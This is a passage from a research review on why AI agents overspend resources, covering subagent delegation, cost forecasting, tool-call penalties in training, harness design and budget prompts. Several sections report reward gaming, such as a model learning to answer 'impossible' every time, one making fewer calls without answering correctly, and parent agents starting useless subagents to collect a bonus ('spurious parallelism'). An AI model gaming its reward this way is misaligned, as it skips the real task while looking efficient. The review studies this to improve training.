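The table is also weak evidence against the idea that models delegate because they are unsure. Qwen3.5 was wrong most often and rarely started a subagent, while Fable 5 had the best score and started the most subagents. The evidence is weak because a model that is often wrong may still be confident. But these results mean that a model's actual chance of failure is a poor guide to how much it will delegate.

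### More money for one agent

These findings don't show that agents should spend less. In a separate test, Benchek and colleagues gave five models spending limits of $1, $5, $10 and $50 per task, which they converted into tokens at each model's prices. They used the simple loop, so each budget went to a single agent.

| Model | Tokens for $1 | Gain from $1 to $5 | Gain from $5 to $10 | Gain from $10 to $50 |
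|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 71,420 | +30.4 | +6.3 | +6.7 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 74,070 | +11.2 | −0.2 | +1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 185,180 | +5.4 | −0.5 | +4.2 |
| Grok 4.5 | 208,330 | +3.5 | −1.8 | +1.1 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 645,160 | +4.1 | +0.5 | 0.0 |

With a limit of $1 per task, Fable 5 scored 11.8% and got nothing on 38.8% of the tasks. Raising the limit to $5 added 30.4 points, or 7.6 points per extra dollar. The next $5 added about 1.3 points per dollar, and the last $40 added about 0.17. That last increase might be worth buying if correct accounts are valuable enough, for example to a company that would otherwise pay an accountant to redo the work.

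Price can't fully explain the differences between models, though Benchek and colleagues attribute them mainly to how few tokens a dollar buys with Fable 5. GPT-5.6-Sol had almost the same number of tokens for $1 and gained much less from a higher limit. Fable 5 also seems to need more tokens to reach any answer. At the $50 limit, its runs cost $32.36 on average, while Muse Spark 1.1's cost $5.25 and scored within four points of Fable 5's.

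Under any one limit, however, a model tended to score lower on the tasks where it spent more. The long runs of coding agents show the same pattern, because hard tasks use more tokens and still go badly. Raising the limit on the same tasks improved the results, so the pattern doesn't show that spending more hurts.

### Which tasks split well

*When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes identifying when delegation would help by looking at how the steps of a run depend on each other. A step depends on an earlier one if removing the earlier step from the agent's history would make the agent's choice at the later step clearly worse. A *bridge edge* is a single dependency that joins two otherwise unconnected groups of steps, and it marks a good place to divide the work.

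In the invoice example, reviewing last month's changes could take 20 steps, but the parent may need only the conclusion. Changing the date function and repairing the tests that the change breaks are harder to separate, because each edit may affect the next test, and the result may call for another edit.

Splitting a run at a bridge reduces re-reading. Two agents that take 20 turns each will together process about half as many tokens as one agent that takes 40. If the second agent needs a 2,000-token result from the first on all 20 of its turns, that adds only 40,000 tokens. Yuan and colleagues prove that splitting at a bridge never increases the number of tokens processed if the whole run is known in advance, but a real agent has to guess where the bridges will be. The proof also ignores compaction, which reduces the number of tokens a single long run processes.

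They then compared a single agent with several multi-agent methods on four kinds of work, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. Three existing multi-agent methods all did worse than the single agent on command-line tasks and on building a software project from a description. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, the single agent solved 76.7% of the command-line tasks. The three methods used more tokens and solved 67.5% to 71.5%.

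Results were better on research reports and everyday office tasks. On the office tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 53.6 alone, and 59.9 and 65.9 with two of the existing methods. With the third it scored 52.7, so splitting doesn't guarantee a gain even on tasks that suit it. With Yuan and colleagues' method, which starts a subagent only where it predicts a bridge, it scored 71.8 and used about as many tokens as the single agent. On the coding work, their method roughly matched the single agent, mostly because it avoided splitting tasks that shouldn't be split.

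Predicting the bridges remains difficult. On the everyday tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the method had an F1 score of 0.66, which combines the share of its splits that were correct with the share of correct splits that it found. Unnecessary splits appeared to hurt results more than missed ones. A subagent that starts in the wrong place may wait for information that never arrives.

Allowing more agents didn't reliably help either. With up to four agents, including the main one, the method scored 71.8 on the everyday tasks and used 185 million input tokens. With up to six, it scored 64.0 and used 352 million. On the research reports, the same change lowered the score from 55.2 to 53.7 and more than doubled token use.

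Letting subagents start their own subagents had a similar effect. On the everyday tasks, the score fell from 71.8 to 66.4 with one extra level and to 63.2 with two.

The best number of agents, four, closely matches the number of separate parts in the work. The everyday tasks had 2.82 bridges on average, and cutting that many bridges leaves 3.82 parts, or about one for each agent. However, Yuan and colleagues had chosen four as their default after pilot tests, and they varied the number with only one model, so the result doesn't establish four as a general rule. The number of separable parts still limits how many agents can help, however uncertain the parent is.

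A good split is also wasted if the model can't manage it. In Writer's tests, Ali and colleagues measured how often six models completed tasks that required them to start subagents and combine the results:

| Model | Score on delegation tasks |
|---|---|
| Palmyra X6 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 0.70 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.58 |
| Gemini Flash 3.5 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0.42 |

Writer makes both the harness and Palmyra X6, the model at the top of the table. The study has only 22 tasks, spread over nine skills, so the difference between 0.85 and 0.86 is too small to be meaningful. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is large enough to take more seriously. Delegating will often fail to reduce a parent agent's uncertainty if the parent writes poor instructions or combines the subagents' reports badly. In Ding and colleagues' comparison, a subagent's mistake spread to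 the final result in over half of the cases where a success turned into a failure.

### Does doubt make an agent start subagents?

None of these studies shows that uncertainty makes agents create more subagents. Ding, Benchek, Yuan, Ali and their colleagues counted subagents or tested their value, but they didn't measure the parent agent's confidence before it delegated. They found that the rate of delegation depends heavily on the model and on how the harness presents its subagents. Training that rewards parallel work could also make an agent delegate often, even when it isn't uncertain.

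Doubt probably still has some effect. OpenAI's list of good uses for subagents includes comparing hypotheses and investigating several possible causes of a failure at once, which an agent does when it doesn't know the answer. Delegating for this reason can make sense if each subagent looks at different evidence. It is much less useful if the subagents only add votes on the same evidence, because voting helps little when each one is close to guessing.

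Removing information from a task and counting the subagents wouldn't show whether uncertainty itself leads an agent to create more of them, because removing information can also add work. If researchers deleted a log entry that identifies the cause of the invoice bug, the agent would have several possible causes to check in parallel, and it might delegate those checks even if it were certain of finding the answer eventually.

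A better test would use the same task and text each time but raise or lower the model's internal confidence signal, as researchers have done with Gemma 3 27B. Experimenters would change the signal as the agent chooses its next action, then count how often it starts a subagent, searches by itself, asks the user or gives an answer. As a control, they would add a random signal of the same strength to check whether any disturbance makes the model delegate more.

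If lowering the confidence signal produced more subagents than the random signal did, doubt would be a cause of subagent creation. If lowering it increased every kind of tool call by the same proportion, doubt would make the agent do more in general, and the effect would not be specific to subagents.

The model's delegation rate would need room to rise or fall. GPT-5.6-Sol already delegates on more than 90% of tasks, so extra doubt could raise its rate only slightly. DeepSeek-V4-Flash would be a better choice because its weights are public and it delegated on about 30% of tasks with Ding and colleagues' general subagents. Researchers would need about 360 independent runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40%.

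Experiments should also include tasks in which only the user knows the missing fact. An agent that uses subagents to resolve its doubt should start them when the answer is somewhere in the files, and ask the user when it isn't. If lower confidence leads to just as many subagents in both cases, the agent is using more resources because it is unsure, whether or not they can help.

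## Why do agents keep spending after it stops helping?

An agent may continue a hopeless run because it expects to succeed soon, because its training never penalized effort, or because the harness keeps it going. None of these explanations requires the agent to be unsure. The evidence is better for training and harnesses, because researchers have changed both and measured the effect on spending. The evidence on expectations comes mostly from asking models for forecasts.

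### Expecting to succeed soon

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can predict how much more they will need to spend. It recorded complete runs, then replayed each one to the same model, turn by turn, with a summary of the resources used so far. After each turn, the model had to either give a range for how much more the task would need or report that the task couldn't be finished within the budget. The questions came only during the replay, so they couldn't affect the original run.

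The five models were GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. They worked in four environments: a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets (Sokoban), questions that take several searches to answer, coding tasks from SWE-bench, and a simulated electronics business. The models had to forecast tokens in the first three environments, and time, warehouse space and dollars in the business.

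In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the models underestimated the resources they still needed more often than they overestimated them. In runs that failed, they predicted success more than 70% of the time after the agent had used 60% of its budget. Predictions of success fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

These two errors are probably connected. A failing agent often continues until it reaches its limit, so a model that wrongly predicts that it will finish will usually also underestimate the resources it will use.

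Models that were better at the tasks weren't reliably better at forecasting, and the correlation between success and forecast quality was only about 0.35. On the search questions, Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate, at 75.8%, but its predicted range contained the true remaining cost only 23.1% of the time, compared with 36.5% for Sonnet 4.6. Weaker models tended to make more optimistic forecasts.

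Seeing part of the run didn't reliably improve the models' judgments either. After seeing some of the moves, Gemini became much better at recognising Sokoban runs that would fail, while Qwen's judgments on SWE-bench got worse. In the simulated business, projecting spending from the average so far was often about as accurate as asking the model.

### Stopping when the model gives up

Lin and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if the harness had ended each run the first time the model answered "impossible". This would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

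| Model | Tokens saved in failed runs, all environments | Coding tasks only | Simulated business only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64.1% | 19.5% | 90.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7% | 50.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 45.2% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 38.8% | 7.0% | 85.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.2% | 29.1% | 41.9% |

The simulated business raises the overall figures, and its failures are partly artificial. A business that can always earn a little more has no natural point of failure, so the researchers paired half of the recorded runs with targets or budgets that those runs had missed. Some of the targets were far out of reach, which should have made the failures easier to recognise.

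The coding results are more relevant to real agents. Savings ranged from 7% to 51%, and no model declared a run impossible that later succeeded. These percentages are rough because each model had only 18 to 40 failed coding runs. On the search questions, most models saved almost nothing because the runs ended within a few turns.

The savings also don't include the tokens needed to ask the question. Asking after every turn means processing the run's history a second time, although caching would reduce the extra computation.

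Whether the rule saves money depends on how much a successful repair is worth. Suppose 40 out of 100 runs fail, at a cost of $3 each. If the rule halves the cost of those failures, it saves $60. If it also stops three runs that would have produced repairs worth $20 each, it loses $60 and breaks even. If each repair is worth more than $20, letting the runs continue is better.

### Can training improve the forecasts?

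Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make these forecasts on simpler Sokoban puzzles. Before this training, it was right about whether the run could still succeed in 25.5% of test cases. Half the test cases were impossible, and it recognised only 4.7% of those. Training on worked examples raised its accuracy to about 90%.

Forecasting the cost was harder. At first, the model's predicted range contained the true remaining cost in 10.5% of the cases that could succeed. This rose to 47% after worked examples and then reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers in practice attempts.

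Reinforcement learning without the worked examples failed because the model learned to answer "impossible" every time. A correct "impossible" earned a reward of 0.2, while an accurate and narrow range could earn up to 1.8. But the untrained model rarely gave a good range, and its average reward was 0.021. Always answering "impossible" would be right in half the cases and earn an average of 0.10, nearly five times as much.

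The skill didn't transfer well between tasks. Models trained in one environment kept only 17% to 36% of their reward in another. They seem to have learned how to format an answer and how many resources a typical run uses in the training environment, more than how to tell in general when a task is going badly. Even a model trained directly on SWE-bench was only 28.9% accurate.

### Overconfidence and doubt

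These results don't fit well with the idea that doubt makes agents use more resources. Models that predicted failing runs would succeed were too confident, and more doubt would have given them a reason to stop.

Suppose the agent working on the invoice bug has a 10% chance of making a repair worth $20, and finishing the run will cost $3. Continuing loses $1 on average. If the agent overestimates its chance at 30% and underestimates the remaining cost at $1.50, it will expect to gain $4.50.

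The two ideas are compatible. An agent can be unsure which line of code causes the wrong date but confident that the next search will reveal it. Doubt about the answer is a reason to search, while doubt about whether the task can be done is a reason to stop. A study that combines both kinds of doubt in one uncertainty score could find that uncertainty raises spending, lowers it or has no effect.

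But BAGEN doesn't show that optimism causes the extra spending. The researchers obtained the forecasts in a replay, and the agent may not have used any such forecast when it chose its actions. The search agents that Zhang and colleagues studied usually kept searching even when their own estimates favoured answering at once, so better estimates alone might not have stopped them. Researchers could test whether optimism is a cause by correcting an agent's forecast during a live run and checking whether the agent stops sooner.

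The models in BAGEN also ran with little or no thinking, and their makers have since released stronger ones. The newer models may forecast better, but success is only weakly linked to forecast quality, so they may not.

### Training that doesn't charge for effort

Many agents learn to use tools through reinforcement learning. The model attempts each task several times, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. In the simplest version, a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and tool calls don't affect the score.

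Suppose the agent is 90% likely to fix the invoice bug now, and another search would raise that to 91%. If a repair is worth $20, the search is worth 20 cents. If it costs 50 cents, the user loses 30 cents on average. Training still favours the search because it raises the expected reward from 0.90 to 0.91. If the reward subtracted the search's price, which is 0.025 of a repair's value, searching would earn 0.885 and the agent would do better to stop.

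A search that doesn't change the chance of success doesn't change the expected reward either, so training gives the agent no incentive to make the search or to skip it.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, trained models with and without a price on tool calls. In one version, an answer found with $m$ calls earned

$$\text{correctness} \times \cos\left(\frac{m\pi}{2m+c}\right)$$

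where correctness is 1 or 0, and $c$ controls how quickly the reward falls. With $c = 4$, as in the search experiments, a correct answer earns 1 with no calls, 0.87 with one, 0.71 with two and 0.50 with four.

The reward multiplies the two parts because adding them would encourage guessing. Suppose four searches raise a model's accuracy from 30% to 70%. If the parts were added, guessing would earn 0.3 + 1 = 1.3 on average, and searching would earn 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2. With multiplication, guessing earns 0.30 and searching earns 0.35. When Wang and colleagues tried addition, the model raised its reward by making fewer calls without answering correctly.

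The table gives their results on questions that take one fact to answer. PPO and GRPO are two standard reinforcement learning methods. The GRPO version used a slightly different penalty, based on the fewest calls in any correct attempt at the same question.

| Model size and method | Searches per question, free calls | Searches per question, priced calls | Accuracy, free calls | Accuracy, priced calls |
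|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, PPO | 3.28 | 1.04 | 44.9% | 44.6% |
| 7 billion parameters, GRPO | 1.70 | 0.99 | 39.9% | 44.4% |
| 3 billion parameters, PPO | 1.74 | 1.01 | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| 3 billion parameters, GRPO | 1.43 | 1.01 | 40.4% | 44.4% |

In the first row, the penalty cut searches by 68% with almost no loss of accuracy, so most of the searches had been unnecessary. Wang and colleagues also prompted the model to search only when necessary. That probably contributed little, because the same kind of instruction barely changed tool use when Sun and colleagues gave it to models they hadn't retrained.

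A penalty for searching can also be too high. Under this formula, the penalty for the first search is 13% of the value of a correct answer, or about $2.70 for a $20 repair. An agent trained with that penalty would skip many searches that its user would be glad to pay for. This may partly explain why the smaller model lost nearly five points of accuracy with PPO.

With the same reward for correctness only, the larger model made almost twice as many searches after training with PPO as after training with GRPO. The lack of a penalty for searching therefore doesn't alone determine how much an agent searches.

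### When free calls lead to fewer calls

Rewarding only correct answers can discourage tool use. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) studied training with GRPO, which scores each attempt against the average for the same question. If two of eight attempts use a tool and both fail, while three of the other six succeed, the average reward is 0.375. The attempts with tools then score 0.375 below average, so training makes tool calls less common. A model that uses tools badly at first may stop calling them before it learns to use them well.

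Without a penalty for tool calls, an agent has less reason to limit them, but whether its tool use grows also depends on whether tools help early in training. They evidently did in Zeng and colleagues' maths experiments, where tool use rose when calls carried no penalty.

Training for correctness may also strengthen an existing habit. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) write in *CARE-PO* that models tend to make too many calls even before agentic training, and that training for long tasks adds to this. They examined 221 runs by two sizes of Qwen3.5 on GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks that need several tools. By their count, 68% of the calls could have been deleted or merged with a neighbouring call without losing the evidence for the answer.

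That figure exaggerates over-use, because the agent couldn't always know beforehand that a search would find nothing. The rate was similar for both model sizes, which Ye and colleagues take as a sign that the training objective is responsible, rather than a particular model's ability. But the two models belong to the same family, so they could share other causes.

Most of the removable calls produced no new information, for example because the agent checked a fact it had already confirmed, and these were the least harmful kind. Wrong answers were more strongly associated with calls that nearly repeated an earlier one, sometimes until the agent ran out of calls, and with clues that the agent found but never followed up.

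Simply penalizing every tool call can make an agent stop using tools. If the penalty depends on the fewest calls in any correct attempt, one lucky guess without tools sets the standard at zero, and every attempt that did research loses reward. In Ye and colleagues' comparison, a 27-billion-parameter model drifted towards making no calls under a conventional efficiency reward. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) also reports that aggressive penalties can make training unstable and lower performance.

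Ye and colleagues addressed this by estimating before training how many calls each task should take and keeping that number fixed. An extra call then uses a third of the allowance on a three-call task, but only a tenth on a ten-call task. The reward also penalizes repeated calls and evidence the agent never found, so the agent gains little by skipping the research.

They trained three model sizes, each with a low-effort and a high-effort setting. On GAIA, five of the six combinations solved more tasks than the original model while making fewer calls, and the sixth solved about as many with 58.6% fewer calls. This is better evidence of over-use than the count of removable calls, because the agents actually worked with fewer calls. But on other question sets, the model with 9 billion parameters made fewer calls and also answered fewer questions correctly.

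*Act Wisely* (Yan and colleagues, 2026) separates the two goals differently, by training the model first to solve the task and then to rely less on tools. The resulting model, Metis, made orders of magnitude fewer tool calls and reasoned more accurately.

The same problem affects tokens. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, says that earlier models trained under rigid token budgets often cut their reasoning short on hard problems, even when they had more tokens available. Moonshot therefore alternated between training with and without a token budget, and applied the budget only to problems that the model already solved often enough. This shortened the output of an earlier model, K2 Thinking, by 25% to 30% with little effect on its scores, and substantially reduced repeated checking. Apparently, some of the checking that looks like doubt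 is a habit that training can remove from a model with little effect on its accuracy.

### Paying a model to start subagents

When Moonshot trained K2.5 to manage subagents, the initial problem was that the parent agent tended to do all the work itself instead of delegating, which the company calls "serial collapse". This is evidence against the idea that models naturally tend to create more agents.

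To encourage delegation, Moonshot added two terms to the reward for solving the task:

$$r = \lambda_1 \, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 \, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The parent earned $r_{\text{parallel}}$ for starting subagents, $r_{\text{finish}}$ for subtasks that the subagents completed, and $r_{\text{perf}}$ for the quality of the final result. Training changed only the parent, although Moonshot started with small models as subagents and later switched to larger ones.

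A parent agent that receives a bonus for starting subagents can collect it by starting many that do nothing useful. *Kimi K2.5* calls this "spurious parallelism" and uses $r_{\text{finish}}$, a reward for completed subtasks, to prevent it. The designers added no penalty for useless subagents, and they reduced both bonuses to zero over the course of training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists the same behaviour among the ways agents can exploit this kind of reward.

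The bonus for completed subtasks doesn't fully prevent a parent from creating subagents that don't help with the task, since the parent could still split off trivial subtasks. Fading out the bonuses protects against this better, because by the end the parent gains nothing from such subagents.

The training also limited time rather than total work. At each stage of a run, it counted the parent's steps plus those of the slowest subagent:

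$$\text{critical steps} = \sum_{t}\left(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\right)$$

If the parent takes one step and starts 10 subagents that take 20 steps each, the stage counts as 21 critical steps, although the agents take 201 steps in total. With 50 such subagents, the total rises to 1,001, but the stage still counts as 21 critical steps. An unnecessary subagent doesn't lower this count, and it raises the count only if it takes more steps than every other subagent. A user who pays by the token would pay much more for 50 subagents than for 10.

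Accuracy and the number of agents working in parallel both increased during training. Moonshot advertises that its Kimi models can use up to 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls in one run. On searches that need many separate facts, the group of agents reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent.

The group was also more accurate. It scored 78.4% on BrowseComp, compared with 60.6% for a single agent. But a single agent that discarded its old history when it ran out of room scored 74.9%, so most of the group's advantage may have come from keeping each history short.

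Heavy use of subagents didn't always save the most time. *SwarmBench* (2026) measured how many subagents each model kept running at once and how much faster this made the work. Kimi K2.5 ran the most at once but sped up the work no more than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash sped up the work the most with a moderate number.

The bonus doesn't seem to have given Moonshot's models a lasting tendency to delegate. Kimi-K3, a later model, delegated less than most of its competitors in Ding and colleagues' office tasks. Moonshot may have trained K3 to delegate using a different method than it used for K2.5, so this is only weak evidence about the bonus.

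Epoch AI, a research group, predicted in *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) that training would replace prompts that fix the number of subagents, and would stop agents from starting 50 subagents for a simple task. Ding and colleagues' results support only part of this prediction. Models now choose the number themselves, but GPT-5.6-Sol still delegated on nearly every task, whether or not the task was suitable.

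### Harnesses that prolong the work

Even a model with good judgment can use more resources than it needs if instructed to. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026), Weinberger and Hozez of the company PointFive varied the wording of requests while keeping the coding task the same. They registered their hypotheses before the experiment, which included seven models, 24 tasks and 4,644 runs.

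Asking the agent to develop several approaches and implement the best one multiplied its reasoning tokens by 2.4 to 7.4, depending on the model. The success rate was 95.2%, compared with 96.5% for the ordinary request. The agent typically worked out about three extra approaches and then discarded them. Repeating the task description word for word barely increased token use, so the increase came from what the instruction asked for rather than its length.

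Instructions that demanded unusual certainty made agents recheck facts they had already settled. The instructions multiplied reasoning tokens by 1.3 to 1.9, and agents typically made about two more tool calls after succeeding. In the most extreme case, an agent reran a passing set of tests six times.

An agent told to be certain is no less sure at the start, but it needs more evidence before it stops. The unreliable test of the invoice repair is right two times in three. An agent that stops at odds of four to one runs it 3.6 times on average, while one that waits for sixteen to one runs it 10.6 times. In Weinberger and Hozez's experiment, the tests always gave the same result on unchanged code, so repeating them provided no new evidence.

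The ordinary request already succeeded on almost every task, so extra work had little room to help. In a separate experiment on harder repository tasks, more thinking effort improved success for some combinations of model and task but only raised the cost for others.

Telling an agent to stop early can also do harm. On one task with an ambiguous description, agents told to make the smallest sufficient change failed the hidden tests in three runs out of five, while agents given the ordinary request passed all five. The missing details were in a requirements file that the first group hadn't read.

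The choice of harness affected cost more than the wording of the request did. With the same models, tasks and prompts, Anthropic's coding harness, Claude Code, cost 5 to 30 times as much per success as a simpler harness, PI.DEV, at similar success rates. Claude Code sent 12 to 15 times as much fixed text with each request to the model and took 2 to 7 times as many turns. About half of its tool calls ran tests, compared with 22% in PI.DEV. The extra text raises the bill even if the agent does the same work, but the additional turns and tests are escalation because the agent is doing more work.

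A default setting can have a similar effect. DeepSeek Harness, another harness, turned on heavy reasoning for every ordinary request. When Weinberger and Hozez let a controller adjust Claude Sonnet 5's reasoning effort there, the average cost of a run fell from 27.5 cents to 7 cents, and all 15 runs still succeeded. The same adjustment in Claude Code cut the cost by only about 19%. Both harnesses ran the same tasks on the same model, so most of that difference came from how the harness had set up the model.

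Developers sometimes prompt agents to use more resources when they are unsure. When Moonshot tested K2.5 on search tasks, it instructed the model: "When facing uncertain information, use search tools to confirm." The prompt also described every problem as very difficult and required the model to use tools, even for easy questions. For the tests with subagents, Moonshot wrote in the tool's description that the model could start several agents at once "whenever possible, to maximize performance". An agent that searches more when it is unsure under such a prompt may just be following instructions.

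A harness can also restart a model that has stopped on its own. Suppose a developer sets the harness to send the agent back to work until every test passes. If the wrong invoice date comes from the payment company's server, no permitted change to the shop's code will fix it. Even if the agent reported this after its first attempt, the harness would keep sending it back until someone stopped the run or it reached a limit. Restarting an agent makes more sense when a reliable check exists and another attempt has a fair chance of passing it.

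Finally, many agents are never shown how much they are using, so they can't weigh a step against the resources it takes. Showing them the figures may not be enough. The models in BAGEN were given the limit and how much they had used, but still predicted that too many failing runs would succeed.

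## Does telling an agent its budget restrain it?

An agent that knows its budget usually achieves more with it, but doesn't always spend less. In some experiments, agents that could see their budget spent slightly more than agents that couldn't. In others, they spent less than half as much, although many still went over the limit. The results depend largely on how the prompt states the budget and which baseline the researchers use.

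### Four ways to state a budget

For the agent with the invoice bug, the four common forms might look like this:

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| A number given once | You may make up to 20 tool calls. |
| A running count | You have used 12 tool calls and have 8 left. |
| A price per call | Each search costs $0.50, and you have $10 in total. |
| Advice for each level | With most of the budget left, try several searches at once. With little left, make one last check and answer. |

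The forms leave the agent with different amounts of work. An agent given a number once has to keep count itself. With a running count, it only has to decide how to use what remains. With a price per call, it can compare the cost of a step with the likely benefit, but it still has to estimate that benefit. An agent given advice has less to decide. Many prompts combine two or more of these forms, and in many experiments the harness also stops the run at the limit.

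### A running count improves how agents use a limit

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, tested a running count called Budget Tracker. Their agents answered questions from BrowseComp using two tools, one for searching the web and one for opening pages. Each tool had its own limit, and the harness ended the run when either ran out. After every result, the tracker showed the agent how much of each limit it had used and how much was left. Agents without the tracker didn't know the limits.

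An agent can't plan around a limit it hasn't been told about. Without the tracker, Gemini 2.5 Pro made 13.77 searches per question under a limit of 30 and 14.24 under a limit of 100. Most of the larger limit went unused because the agent usually stopped once it concluded that its answer was good enough or that it was stuck.

In the study's headline result, a tracked agent with a limit of 10 achieved similar accuracy to an untracked agent with a limit of 100, with 40.4% fewer searches and 31.3% lower cost. The lower limit explains the whole saving. Without the tracker, cutting the limit from 100 to 10 reduced searches by 45% and cost by 47%, while accuracy fell from 12.6% to 10.3%.

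At the same limit of 10, the tracked agent cost more than the untracked one (6.8 cents per question, compared with 5.2). It searched slightly more (8.48 searches, compared with 7.87) and opened almost twice as many pages. Its accuracy was also higher, at 12.8% compared with 10.3%, so each additional correct answer cost an extra 64 cents. The extra spending is worthwhile if a correct answer is worth more than that.

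Liu and colleagues repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Flash on retail customer-service tasks and with Gemini 3 Flash Preview on the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified. In the table, "calls" means all tool calls, except on the web questions, where it means searches.

| Task and limit | Calls without tracker | Calls with tracker | Cost without tracker | Cost with tracker | Success without tracker | Success with tracker |
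|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web questions, 10 | 7.87 | 8.48 | 5.2¢ | 6.8¢ | 10.3% | 12.8% |
| Customer service, 10 | 6.29 | 5.38 | 2.64¢ | 2.72¢ | 47.8% | 55.5% |
| Customer service, 30 | 6.59 | 6.66 | 2.89¢ | 3.00¢ | 59.0% | 61.4% |
| Customer service, 50 | 6.59 | 6.82 | 2.89¢ | 3.04¢ | 59.0% | 63.2% |
| Coding, 50 | 46.0 | 45.7 | 18.50¢ | 18.88¢ | 36.8% | 55.4% |
| Coding, 70 | 53.6 | 55.1 | 21.59¢ | 23.31¢ | 63.0% | 70.0% |

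The tracker raised both success and cost in all six comparisons. The agent made fewer calls in only two of them, and its cost still rose slightly in those two, perhaps because it had more text to read and reasoned more about its budget.

The largest gain came on the coding tasks with a limit of 50 calls, where success rose by 18.6 points for about a third of a cent. Without the tracker, agents used 46 of their 50 calls on average, so the harness must have stopped many of them before they finished. Raising their limit to 60 brought success to 53.2%, which confirms that many of the interrupted runs were close to a repair. An agent that sees only five calls left can stop exploring and submit what it has. With a limit of 70, fewer runs were likely to be interrupted, and the tracker's benefit shrank to seven points.

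*Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions* provides evidence on how tight a limit should be. McCleary and Ghawaly (2026) showed six models their remaining searches and tokens at each step, and removed the search tool once the searches ran out. On HotpotQA questions, the models' average accuracy was 56% with one search, 71% with two and 75% with three. The average was still 75% with no limit on searches, and three of the models did worse than with three searches.

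However, a limit of three searches would be a poor general rule. On simpler trivia questions, DeepSeek V3 scored 71% with that limit and 86% with no limit. Every agent in the experiment could see its budget, so the experiment measures the effect of the limit, not the effect of knowing about it.

Asking the agent to plan its work around the budget before starting also helped. With unlimited searches and a cap on tokens, planning raised the six models' average accuracy on HotpotQA from 75% to 80%, though the strongest model, o4-mini, did not improve. Again, the comparison doesn't show whether the models needed to be told the budget to plan well.

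### Advice can turn a budget into a target

Budget Tracker doesn't isolate the effect of a running count either, because the first prompt also included advice on what to do at four levels of remaining budget. With at least 70% left, the agent should make three to five different searches at once and open two or three pages. Below 30%, it should make one focused search. Below 10%, it should avoid the tool that has nearly run out, and give no answer if it remains unsure and can't search any more.

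This advice may have caused some of the extra resource use. An agent that follows it and starts with a batch of five searches uses half of a ten-search budget in one step. The count also came with the sentence "Make the best use of the available resources", which encourages an agent to continue as much as to economise. To separate the effects, researchers would have to show some agents the count without the advice.

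Liu and colleagues went further with BATS, a harness that uses the remaining budget to plan the search and check the answers. When the agent proposes an answer, the model compares it with each condition in the question, then accepts the answer, continues on the same path, or abandons it for another. In the main test, the harness kept starting new attempts even after accepting an answer, until the budget for one of the tools ran out.

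With limits of 100 searches and 100 page views, BATS nearly doubled Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on BrowseComp, from 12.6% to 24.6%. Searches per question rose from 14 to 87, and the cost per question rose from about 10 cents to $1.10, so each additional correct answer cost around $8. An analyst who needs one difficult fact might pay that, but someone who set a limit of 100 searches as a precaution would be surprised that the agent used most of them.

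Much of this spending was optional. When the harness stopped at the first answer that passed its check, accuracy was 18.7%. On a set of Chinese-language questions, this version reached 37% accuracy for about 23 cents per question, while repeated runs followed by a majority vote cost over 50 cents to match that. BATS is therefore a better choice than voting for a user who has already decided to spend more, but it doesn't help the user decide how much to spend.

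### Prices cut spending on single tasks

The largest reductions in spending came when researchers told agents what each tool cost. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) added prices to 765 tasks from StableToolBench, a benchmark that simulates thousands of online services. For each task, the agent had 50 units to spend and could choose from 20 tools with random prices between 5 and 50 units per call. One version of the prompt left out the costs, while the other listed the prices and the agent's spending so far. In both versions the agent could overspend, but an over-budget task didn't count as solved.

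| Model | Prices and spending shown? | Average spending | Tasks over budget | Tasks solved within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | No | 102.1 | 65.5% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Yes | 43.4 | 32.8% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5 nano | No | 145.8 | 75.3% | 18.1% |
| GPT-5 nano | Yes | 38.1 | 12.4% | 48.5% |

Spending fell by 57% for GPT-4.1 mini and 74% for GPT-5 nano, mostly because the agents made fewer calls. Dividing total spending by the average price per call gives a drop from about 3.6 to 1.8 calls per task for GPT-4.1 mini, and from 5.2 to 1.9 for GPT-5 nano. The agents also chose somewhat cheaper tools. When they didn't know the prices, they paid about 28 units per call, which is what picking tools at random would have cost.

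GPT-4.1 mini stayed well within its budget on average but exceeded it on almost a third of the tasks, often because it kept retrying or exploring without success. That average might satisfy a user who wants to control a monthly bill, but it wouldn't satisfy one who can't exceed 50 units on any single task.

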